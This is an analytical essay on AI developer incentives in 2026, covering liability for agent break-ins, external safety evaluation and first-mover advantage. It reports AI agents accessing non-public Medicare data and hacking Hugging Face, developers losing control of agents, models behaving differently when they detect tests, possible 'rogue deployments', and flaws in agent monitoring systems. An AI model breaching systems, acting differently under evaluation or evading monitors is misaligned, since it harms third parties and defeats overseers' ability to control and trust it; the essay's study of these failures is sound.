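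The Australian case has the best-documented timeline. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12. It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The government was also slow, and the Prime Minister's office heard nothing for another nine days.

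OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. The known cost fell on Australian taxpayers, who paid for overnight security work, a taskforce and a government review. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and set up its own local taskforce. The agent had broken no current Australian law, and the police had opened no investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported in November that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

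OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to tell victims, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. OpenAI has since become faster at giving notice, at least by its own account. Its strategy chief said it notified New South Wales of a later breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*.

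The best evidence against the condition is how much OpenAI did in response. It reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, tightened its security and paused some of its work. The Australian Prime Minister called the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI may well have lost more from it and the related incidents than the agency did. However, OpenAI largely chose to take on these losses, and a rival in the same position, or OpenAI in a tighter race, could choose to do less.

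A developer also pays nothing for harm that nobody discovers. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK reports that it had made only 27 such incidents public when the state sued. Many of the rest may have harmed no one outside the company, but outsiders cannot tell, so any estimate of total damage is too uncertain to calculate precisely what share developers pay for.

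### What the law puts back on developers

California sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court-ordered changes, the return of any money gained unfairly, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court might instead count each misleading statement to the public separately, and an order to give up profits could cost far more than the penalties. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

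In an earlier suit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* reports that the group wants an injunction and its legal costs, but no damages. A win could make OpenAI more careful, but it would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

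The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The inquiry reportedly concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. Such a case can punish a company for misleading its customers about safety, but it is poorly suited to making the company compensate a third party whose servers it broke into.

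Much of the other litigation leaves the same gap. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, mainly for harm to children and other users. If OpenAI lost, it might pay for more of the harm to its users, but that would not help bystanders, who never chose the product. A suit by the Canadian province of British Columbia does concern bystanders. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of failing to report an attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT before a school shooting. If the province wins, developers will have to pay for at least some harm to bystanders.

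The European Union relies on fines. Under its AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models that breaks its duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These duties include testing models and reporting serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* notes. The 15 million euro limit applies only to companies with turnover below 500 million euros. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace for a full year, its maximum fine would be just under $1 billion.

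In the earlier example, the right liability was a fifth of the harm. By that standard, a $1 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would be enough for a harm of about $5 billion, which is probably far more than any of the three break-ins cost. But the fine is not certain, and the maximum is the same whether a company breaks a reporting duty without causing harm or causes a disaster.

Insurance may not cover damages that a developer cannot pay. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered them optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves the developer to pay more of the damages itself, which should encourage care as long as it can pay. If it cannot, the victim loses the only other source of compensation.

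As of early December 2026, no public report shows that a court or regulator has imposed a penalty over any of the three break-ins, though a private settlement could have gone unannounced. The lack of reported penalties is weak evidence that none will follow, because lawsuits of this kind take years and California filed its case only weeks ago. Australia also plans to create a regulator with "significant penalties" and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, but it does not intend to introduce the legislation until 2027.

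### Damage no company could pay for

These remedies fail for a sufficiently large disaster. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If a court could take all of that, and the right liability were again a fifth of the harm, the threat of losing everything would be enough to deter disasters of up to $7.5 trillion. The true limit is much lower, because the company would be worth much less after causing a disaster. Above the limit, the company loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

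Developers might still be careful, since a disaster on that scale could ruin the company and kill its staff. The threat of ruin is already counted, because a company can lose no more than everything it has. The threat to the lives of founders and employees is an additional incentive, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that every team suffers a disaster in full. But a failure could wreck hospitals or power grids in another country and leave every employee unhurt.

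Even if everyone were at risk, founders who feared only for their own lives would consider only a tiny part of the harm. Someone who accepts a 1 per cent chance of dying in return for an enormous prize may be making a reasonable personal choice. But if the same gamble exposes eight billion other people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, mostly among people who had no say. Fear also restrains developers less if they think a rival will take the risk anyway, which is the trap Dziuda describes (see the previous section).

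Shared ruin matters because it distinguishes a race to the bottom from Deadlock. The 2026 incidents suggest that the harm from smaller failures is partly shared too. Australia is preparing rules for all AI developers after a breach by one of them, so each company bears only some of the consequences of its own carelessness, along with some of the consequences of its rivals'.

### Grade: met

Developers do not pay for most of the harm they could cause. This conclusion rests mainly on large disasters, where a company cannot pay more than its assets are worth, however well the courts work. For small break-ins the evidence is more mixed, since OpenAI's spending on its own response may have exceeded the damage. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta could pay more because a court could also reach the assets of their other businesses, but those assets are limited too.

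The grade for ordinary harms should fall to "partly met" if a court orders a developer to surrender a large amount of profit, or if penalties rise with the damage. For catastrophic harms, it should fall only if developers have to pay for the risk before any harm occurs, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance priced by how dangerous their systems are.

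## Whether anyone outside a company can check its safety

Courts and customers can punish only the carelessness they find out about, and companies cannot rely on a rival's safety promises without a way to check them. When nobody outside a company can verify its safety, the company has less incentive to be careful, and any agreement between rivals to be careful is weaker.

A check does not have to be perfect to help. In the first section's example, if one company took care, the other got 3 by taking care too and 4 by cutting corners, or only 2 if customers noticed. If customers notice with probability *q*, cutting corners pays 4 − 2*q* on average, so care is the better choice when *q* is above one half. False alarms raise the bar. If customers wrongly suspect a careful company with probability *f*, and suspicion costs it the same 2, then care wins only if

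3 − 2*f* > 4 − 2*q*, which simplifies to *q* − *f* > 1/2.

A test that catches 80 per cent of careless companies but also flags 40 per cent of careful ones is therefore not good enough.

Rivals need a check that raises their confidence in each other. In the stag hunt, a company should take care only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent confident that its rival is careful, and the rival then passes an inspection that catches 80 per cent of careless companies and wrongly fails 10 per cent of careful ones. The company's confidence rises to 82 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the inspection caught only 30 per cent of careless companies, a pass would raise its confidence to only 56 per cent, and it should still cut corners.

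Nobody can inspect safety as a whole, so it helps to ask separately whether the model is safe, whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether a claimed delay is real, and how much the company spends on safety.

### Is the model safe?

A customer can try a model and read its system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. This helps with everyday faults but much less with rare or deliberate misbehaviour, and the card is the developer's own account.

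Rival AI companies know better than other outsiders what to look for. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. The companies tested only models that were already public, so neither learned anything about the other's upcoming models.

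Some outside testers get access to models before release. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary in September 2026 of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had let it use remotely for 10 business days (METR, 2026). METR ran five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. It did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a launch.

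More days of testing would not fix the main problems. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another nonprofit-style evaluator of AI risks, points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so long before there was a final version to test. How dangerous a model is also depends on how well the company watches it. Models can sometimes recognise a test, too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them, which lowers *q* by an unknown amount.

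Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but OpenAI has said that this is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Measuring ability has become difficult too. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. By May, it was describing results above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

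Much of the reassurance outsiders can offer rests on what models are unable to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down. An evaluator who can show that a model is too weak to do great harm does not need to know how it would behave if it were stronger. METR expected the agents' abilities to grow substantially within months. Once models are capable of great harm, reassurance will have to rest on how they would behave, which is what tests measure worst.

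### Did the company run the tests it promised?

This ought to be easier, because it is a question about records. But someone has to decide what the promise meant.

OpenAI wrote its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and is critical of OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these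 safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the same text and found no ambiguity. OpenAI may be right about what it intended, but under its interpretation the safeguards depend on an ability it cannot reliably measure. It is hard to see how an outsider could ever show that the safeguards were required. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and no independent body had the power to settle the dispute before release.

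The dispute happened only because OpenAI had published both its rule and its reasoning. Breaches are even easier to spot when a rule includes precise numbers. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see that the score exceeded the limit, but no one could rule on whether xAI's excuse was valid. Outsiders also could not verify a Google spokesperson's statement to the Midas Project that the company had run additional safety evaluations on an upgraded version of its Deep Think mode.

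Outsiders have good reason not to rely on a company's word about its safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Expert reviewers can catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research, using some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey that the report partly relied on. METR said the report alone did not establish that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared elsewhere.

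Governments have more power than reviewers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027, so a company that breaks its safety commitments can also be breaking the law. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Governments' power to demand answers may be more useful than such penalties. The best evidence that an outsider can check a company's account is that California's investigators learned of the dozens of incidents OpenAI had not made public, though they did so through a law enforcement investigation after the event.

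Regular audits would happen whether or not something had gone wrong. Illinois' SB 315 requires them every year from 2028, and California's auditor register should make it easier to find a qualified auditor. But an auditor can only check whether a company did what it was supposed to do. Anthropic wrote a separate document to satisfy SB 53 that is less detailed than its voluntary policy. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against this document because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. Because the industry releases models every few weeks, an annual audit would also miss a lot unless the auditor looked at each release.

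Gallagher prefers a comparison with company accounts. An expert nonprofit writes America's accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so a company does not write the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that the technology is changing too fast for officials to set good standards now. That is a fair argument against detailed legislation, but it isn't a reason to let companies judge their own compliance.

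### The new evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

METR has the widest access of any evaluator. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge the redactions publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

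OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations and narrower assignments. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Notable terms |
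|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Anthropic pays for the work |
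| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
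| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings will be public |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

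Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI picked credible partners for valuable work but has not kept Altman's promise. A particularly important term he quotes bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

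That right to describe what is missing is an improvement on earlier in the year. Any of the four developers in METR's spring report could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so the published findings cover only companies willing to stay to the end. During a summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

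The most informative outside report so far came from METR's study of Anthropic's research, which Anthropic says is separate from its embedded programme. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two but it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it misled readers about how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

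In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own rules. METR would have had trouble making either judgement without inside access.

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

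If McCandlish is right, competition makes safety harder to verify, because the evidence that would let a rival confirm Anthropic's account would also help that rival catch up. A carmaker, by contrast, can publish its crash tests without revealing how its engine works. An auditor could see everything and publish only the conclusions, but rivals and customers would then have to trust the auditor.

METR has a fairly good claim to that trust. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also been open about depending on good relations with them. In the spring report, it admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Accenture is harder to regard as independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI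 from going rogue*, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

Even a fully independent evaluator may not have enough people. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

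### Is a claimed delay real?

Customers and rivals can see when a company releases a model, but not why it chose that date. A late launch may reflect caution, a failed training run or a shortage of chips. When Anthropic says it has delayed training, outsiders do not even have a launch date to check the claim against.

To confirm a delay, an auditor would have to establish that the work stopped and that the company would otherwise have continued it. The auditor could establish the first from computer logs, but the second is harder and would require plans written before anyone thought of announcing a delay. A government could measure a data centre's power use without the company's help, but high power use may come from serving customers rather than from the work that was supposed to stop.

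The auditor would also have to check how the company used the model internally, because a developer can postpone a public launch while its own researchers use the model to build the next one. METR's study of Anthropic shows that an outsider can track this, because Anthropic told METR when unreleased models became available to most employees.

But the study's main estimate is too rough to detect a modest slowdown. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, the new figure would still be well within that range. Logs of particular training runs would show a slowdown much more clearly. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so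 METR may well be able to tell if that run stops, but none of OpenAI's four evaluators has the stated task of confirming a delay.

A rival deciding whether to slow down needs this check more than any other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a benefit in one company's restraint, but that benefit depends on the check, because without it rivals have only the company's announcement to rely on.

### How much does the company spend on safety?

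Few figures on safety spending are public, and those that are can be hard to interpret. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that averages $200 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of its annual revenue, estimated by doubling the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. But the $1 billion is a minimum and a forecast, so it isn't a reliable measure of the company's safety budget.

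Even a complete figure for safety spending would depend on what the company counted as safety work. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find faults in its training runs, which may make the models safer and will probably also make them better products. Teaching a model to follow instructions has the same two effects. A company could therefore double its reported safety spending by relabelling work it already does.

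Financial auditors cannot verify how much a company spends on safety, because no accounting standard defines safety spending. Counting staff has the same problem. Tom's Guide repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on human-level AI and fewer than 200 specifically on safety, but the ratio depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Rivals who wanted to agree on a minimum would do better to promise a specific share of computing power to named projects, because an evaluator with access to the logs could verify it.

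### Grade: met

The condition is that outsiders *cannot* check safety, so "met" is the bad result.

| Check | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe? | Partly met | It becomes "met" if evaluators can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, and "not met" if tests reliably predict how capable models behave in real use |
| Did the company run the tests it promised? | Partly met | An independent body that can settle disputes before release |
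| Is a claimed delay real? | Met | A public finding on a delay by an evaluator who has seen the plans and training logs |
| How much does the company spend on safety? | Met | A shared definition and audited figures |

The overall grade is "met" because the checks that rivals would need for a mutual promise are the weakest, and because only two of the five developers give the most extensive access. This grade is less certain than the one for external harm, since evaluators learned much more in 2026 than before. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes requiring audits and embedded evaluators by law, which suggests that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they are feasible.

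Most of the criticism in this section concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, largely because they let evaluators in and published the terms. A developer that let no evaluators in would give critics much less to write about, so the amount of criticism is a poor guide to which companies are hardest to check. The overall grade should fall to "partly met" if a third developer grants access like METR's at Anthropic, and if embedded evaluators show they can publish a damaging finding with the evidence for it.

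## How much being first is worth

When a developer cannot check whether its rivals are being careful, how safely it can take time to test its model depends on what it would lose if they got ahead. It can test properly if a late release would only lose it a few weeks of extra sales, but if being late could leave it behind for good, every week of testing adds to that risk.

Being first could bring a company extra sales while its model is the best available. It could also bring lasting market share if customers stay after rivals catch up, whether because they are used to the product, because switching is expensive, or because the company has used their data to improve the product. The largest possible prize is a decisive lead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

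| Prize | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | A company's growth jumps when it takes the lead and slows when it loses it | Growth is the same whoever has the best model |
| Lasting market share | A former leader keeps its customers after a rival offers something better at a similar price | Customers leave soon after a better or cheaper model appears |
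| A decisive lead | The gap between the leader and its rivals widens as AI does more of the research | The gap stays the same or shrinks |

These prizes differ enormously in size. For a company that sells $70 billion of AI a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, having the best model would bring in about $1.9 billion if it raised sales by a fifth for seven weeks. If a third of that extra business then stayed for three years, the company would gain another $14 billion. A decisive lead could be worth trillions. The fifth, the third and the three years are invented, but the ranking would be the same even if they were quite different.

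### Extra sales from the best model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that held a model back for two months of testing would typically miss one period in the lead, but would have a fair chance of another within the year. However, the count gives equal weight to narrow and large leads, and customers may not notice the narrow ones.

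Short leads can still be lucrative. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, citing the company's IPO prospectus. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that new models seem to trigger the company's growth.

That 80 per cent is an upper limit on what new models add, and the true share is probably much lower. When Anthropic releases a new Claude, many customers switch from an older one that they would otherwise have kept paying for. Suppose that $80 of every $100 comes from new models, and that customers would have spent $60 of that $80 on older models if the new ones had come late. The new models then earned the company an extra $20. Nobody has published the real figure for the $60 in this example.

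A better test is what happens to a company when it slips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places as the faster-growing company:

| | Growth in second quarter | Growth in third quarter | Third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 145% | about 45% | about $17 billion |
| OpenAI | 18% | about 50% | $10 billion |

The OpenAI growth rates come from Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their revenue totals.

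Model quality explains part of the swing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models did poorly in practical use for a while, that users disliked several versions of Opus, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra only began rolling out in September, so it could have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how one Anthropic model retained customers' data, and claims that demand is seasonal. OpenAI also made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. With so much changing at once, nobody can say how much of the swing came from having the better model.

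The swing also did less damage than it looks from the growth rates. Anthropic added more than $5 billion of revenue in its bad quarter, while OpenAI added a little over $3 billion in its good one. Falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth, but Anthropic kept the business it already had.

### Lasting market share

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave the main economic argument for expecting a lasting winner. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. If training costs $5 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $500 from each, while one with 50 million has to recover only $100. Vipra and Korinek also judged first-mover advantages to be high, provided the company keeps spending on deployment,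 marketing and distribution. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several can.

The cost argument depends on size, and a company can be big without being first. Google already has billions of users, and it could spread the cost of a model over them even if the model came out months after a competitor's.

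When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI was the clear leader. Its share of business use then fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025, behind Anthropic at 32 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Those figures come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they need some confirmation. Revenue has moved in the same direction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but that Anthropic's was higher by the third quarter of 2026.

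Contracts do little to keep business customers from leaving. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment and can cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one of them could cut revenue by around 5 per cent. In 2025, Anthropic billed 83 per cent of its revenue by usage, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), so a customer can leave gradually by sending more of its work elsewhere.

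Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). These marketplaces also sell other developers' models, so customers can switch models without changing suppliers.

Usage can shift quickly between models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled 13 per cent of text traffic in April and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. Developers apparently moved their cheap, high-volume work to open-weight models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. Developers also switch models unusually easily, and a bank that has spent a year fitting Claude into its systems would probably find it harder to leave.

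There is also evidence that customers stay. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. This means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year before, so if the two figures cover the same sales, roughly three-quarters of it comes from existing customers. Few of them can have left. But the product was improving quickly and demand was booming, and these customers may well have been buying from OpenAI at the same time. Nobody knows what they would do if Claude were second-best for a year, because that hasn't happened.

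Habit may be stronger among ordinary users than among companies that pay by usage. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first popular chatbot, and by late 2025 people were sending it more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. A person with years of conversations in ChatGPT has a reason to stay that those companies don't have.

The launch-date model in the second section gives some idea of how much lasting market share would make companies rush. In its example with independent risks, both companies wait for their tests if an early launcher would keep less than about 66 per cent of a two-company market. OpenAI's early start left it with a quarter of business use in a market with more than two sellers. The two figures are not directly comparable, but starting early does not seem to have given OpenAI anywhere near the share that makes companies in the model rush.

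### A decisive lead through self-improvement

AI models already help researchers write code and run experiments. The argument for a decisive lead is that a developer with a better model can therefore build the next one sooner, and that the next model will help even more, so the developer pulls further ahead.

The process speeds up only if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder. Suppose each generation of model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement also takes twice as much work to find, each generation takes as long as the last. If it takes three times as much work, progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In that case, if the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the sixth just under three.

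If progress accelerates, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability. A company six months ahead starts with an advantage of half a generation, and by the sixth generation it is more than two generations ahead. Its rival still reaches each generation six months later, but that may be enough time for the leader to do things the rival cannot undo. This resembles the worst case in Polborn's model, where a small advantage decides the winner and every developer drops all its restrictions.

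Rivals could still close the gap by hiring the leader's staff, working out its methods from its products, or buying more chips. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, list other things that could hold progress to its present rate: shortages of computing power or data, diminishing returns to research effort, and models that get better at mathematics and code without getting better at messier work.

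Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at "closing the loop", the core of its plan, according to Mowshowitz's account of its prospectus. He equates the phrase with recursive self-improvement. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic added that it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It said that none of its current models had yet crossed that threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had not always noticed an acceleration promptly.

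Anthropic's prospectus may overstate both the risks and the prize, since companies list every risk they can think of and a company selling shares has good reason to make the prize sound enormous. But Anthropic can be sued for misleading investors, and its claim that it must automate its research to survive is unlikely to reassure them. The amended filing also says that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The two statements are compatible if people can stay in charge of a heavily automated process. If they can't, Anthropic has told investors that it can't survive without doing something it thinks is unsafe.

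### What the measurements show

The share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to an index the company published in September. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that counted as "led" by Claude.

The share of research that AI does also differs from how much AI speeds research up. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, and 90 per cent to increase it tenfold. Under this formula most of the acceleration comes at the end, since going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the factor from 10 to 100. Both believers and sceptics should therefore expect a modest effect today.

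Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Under the formula, research would then go a hundred times faster, but the formula leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for chips. Including it would make the figure much lower.

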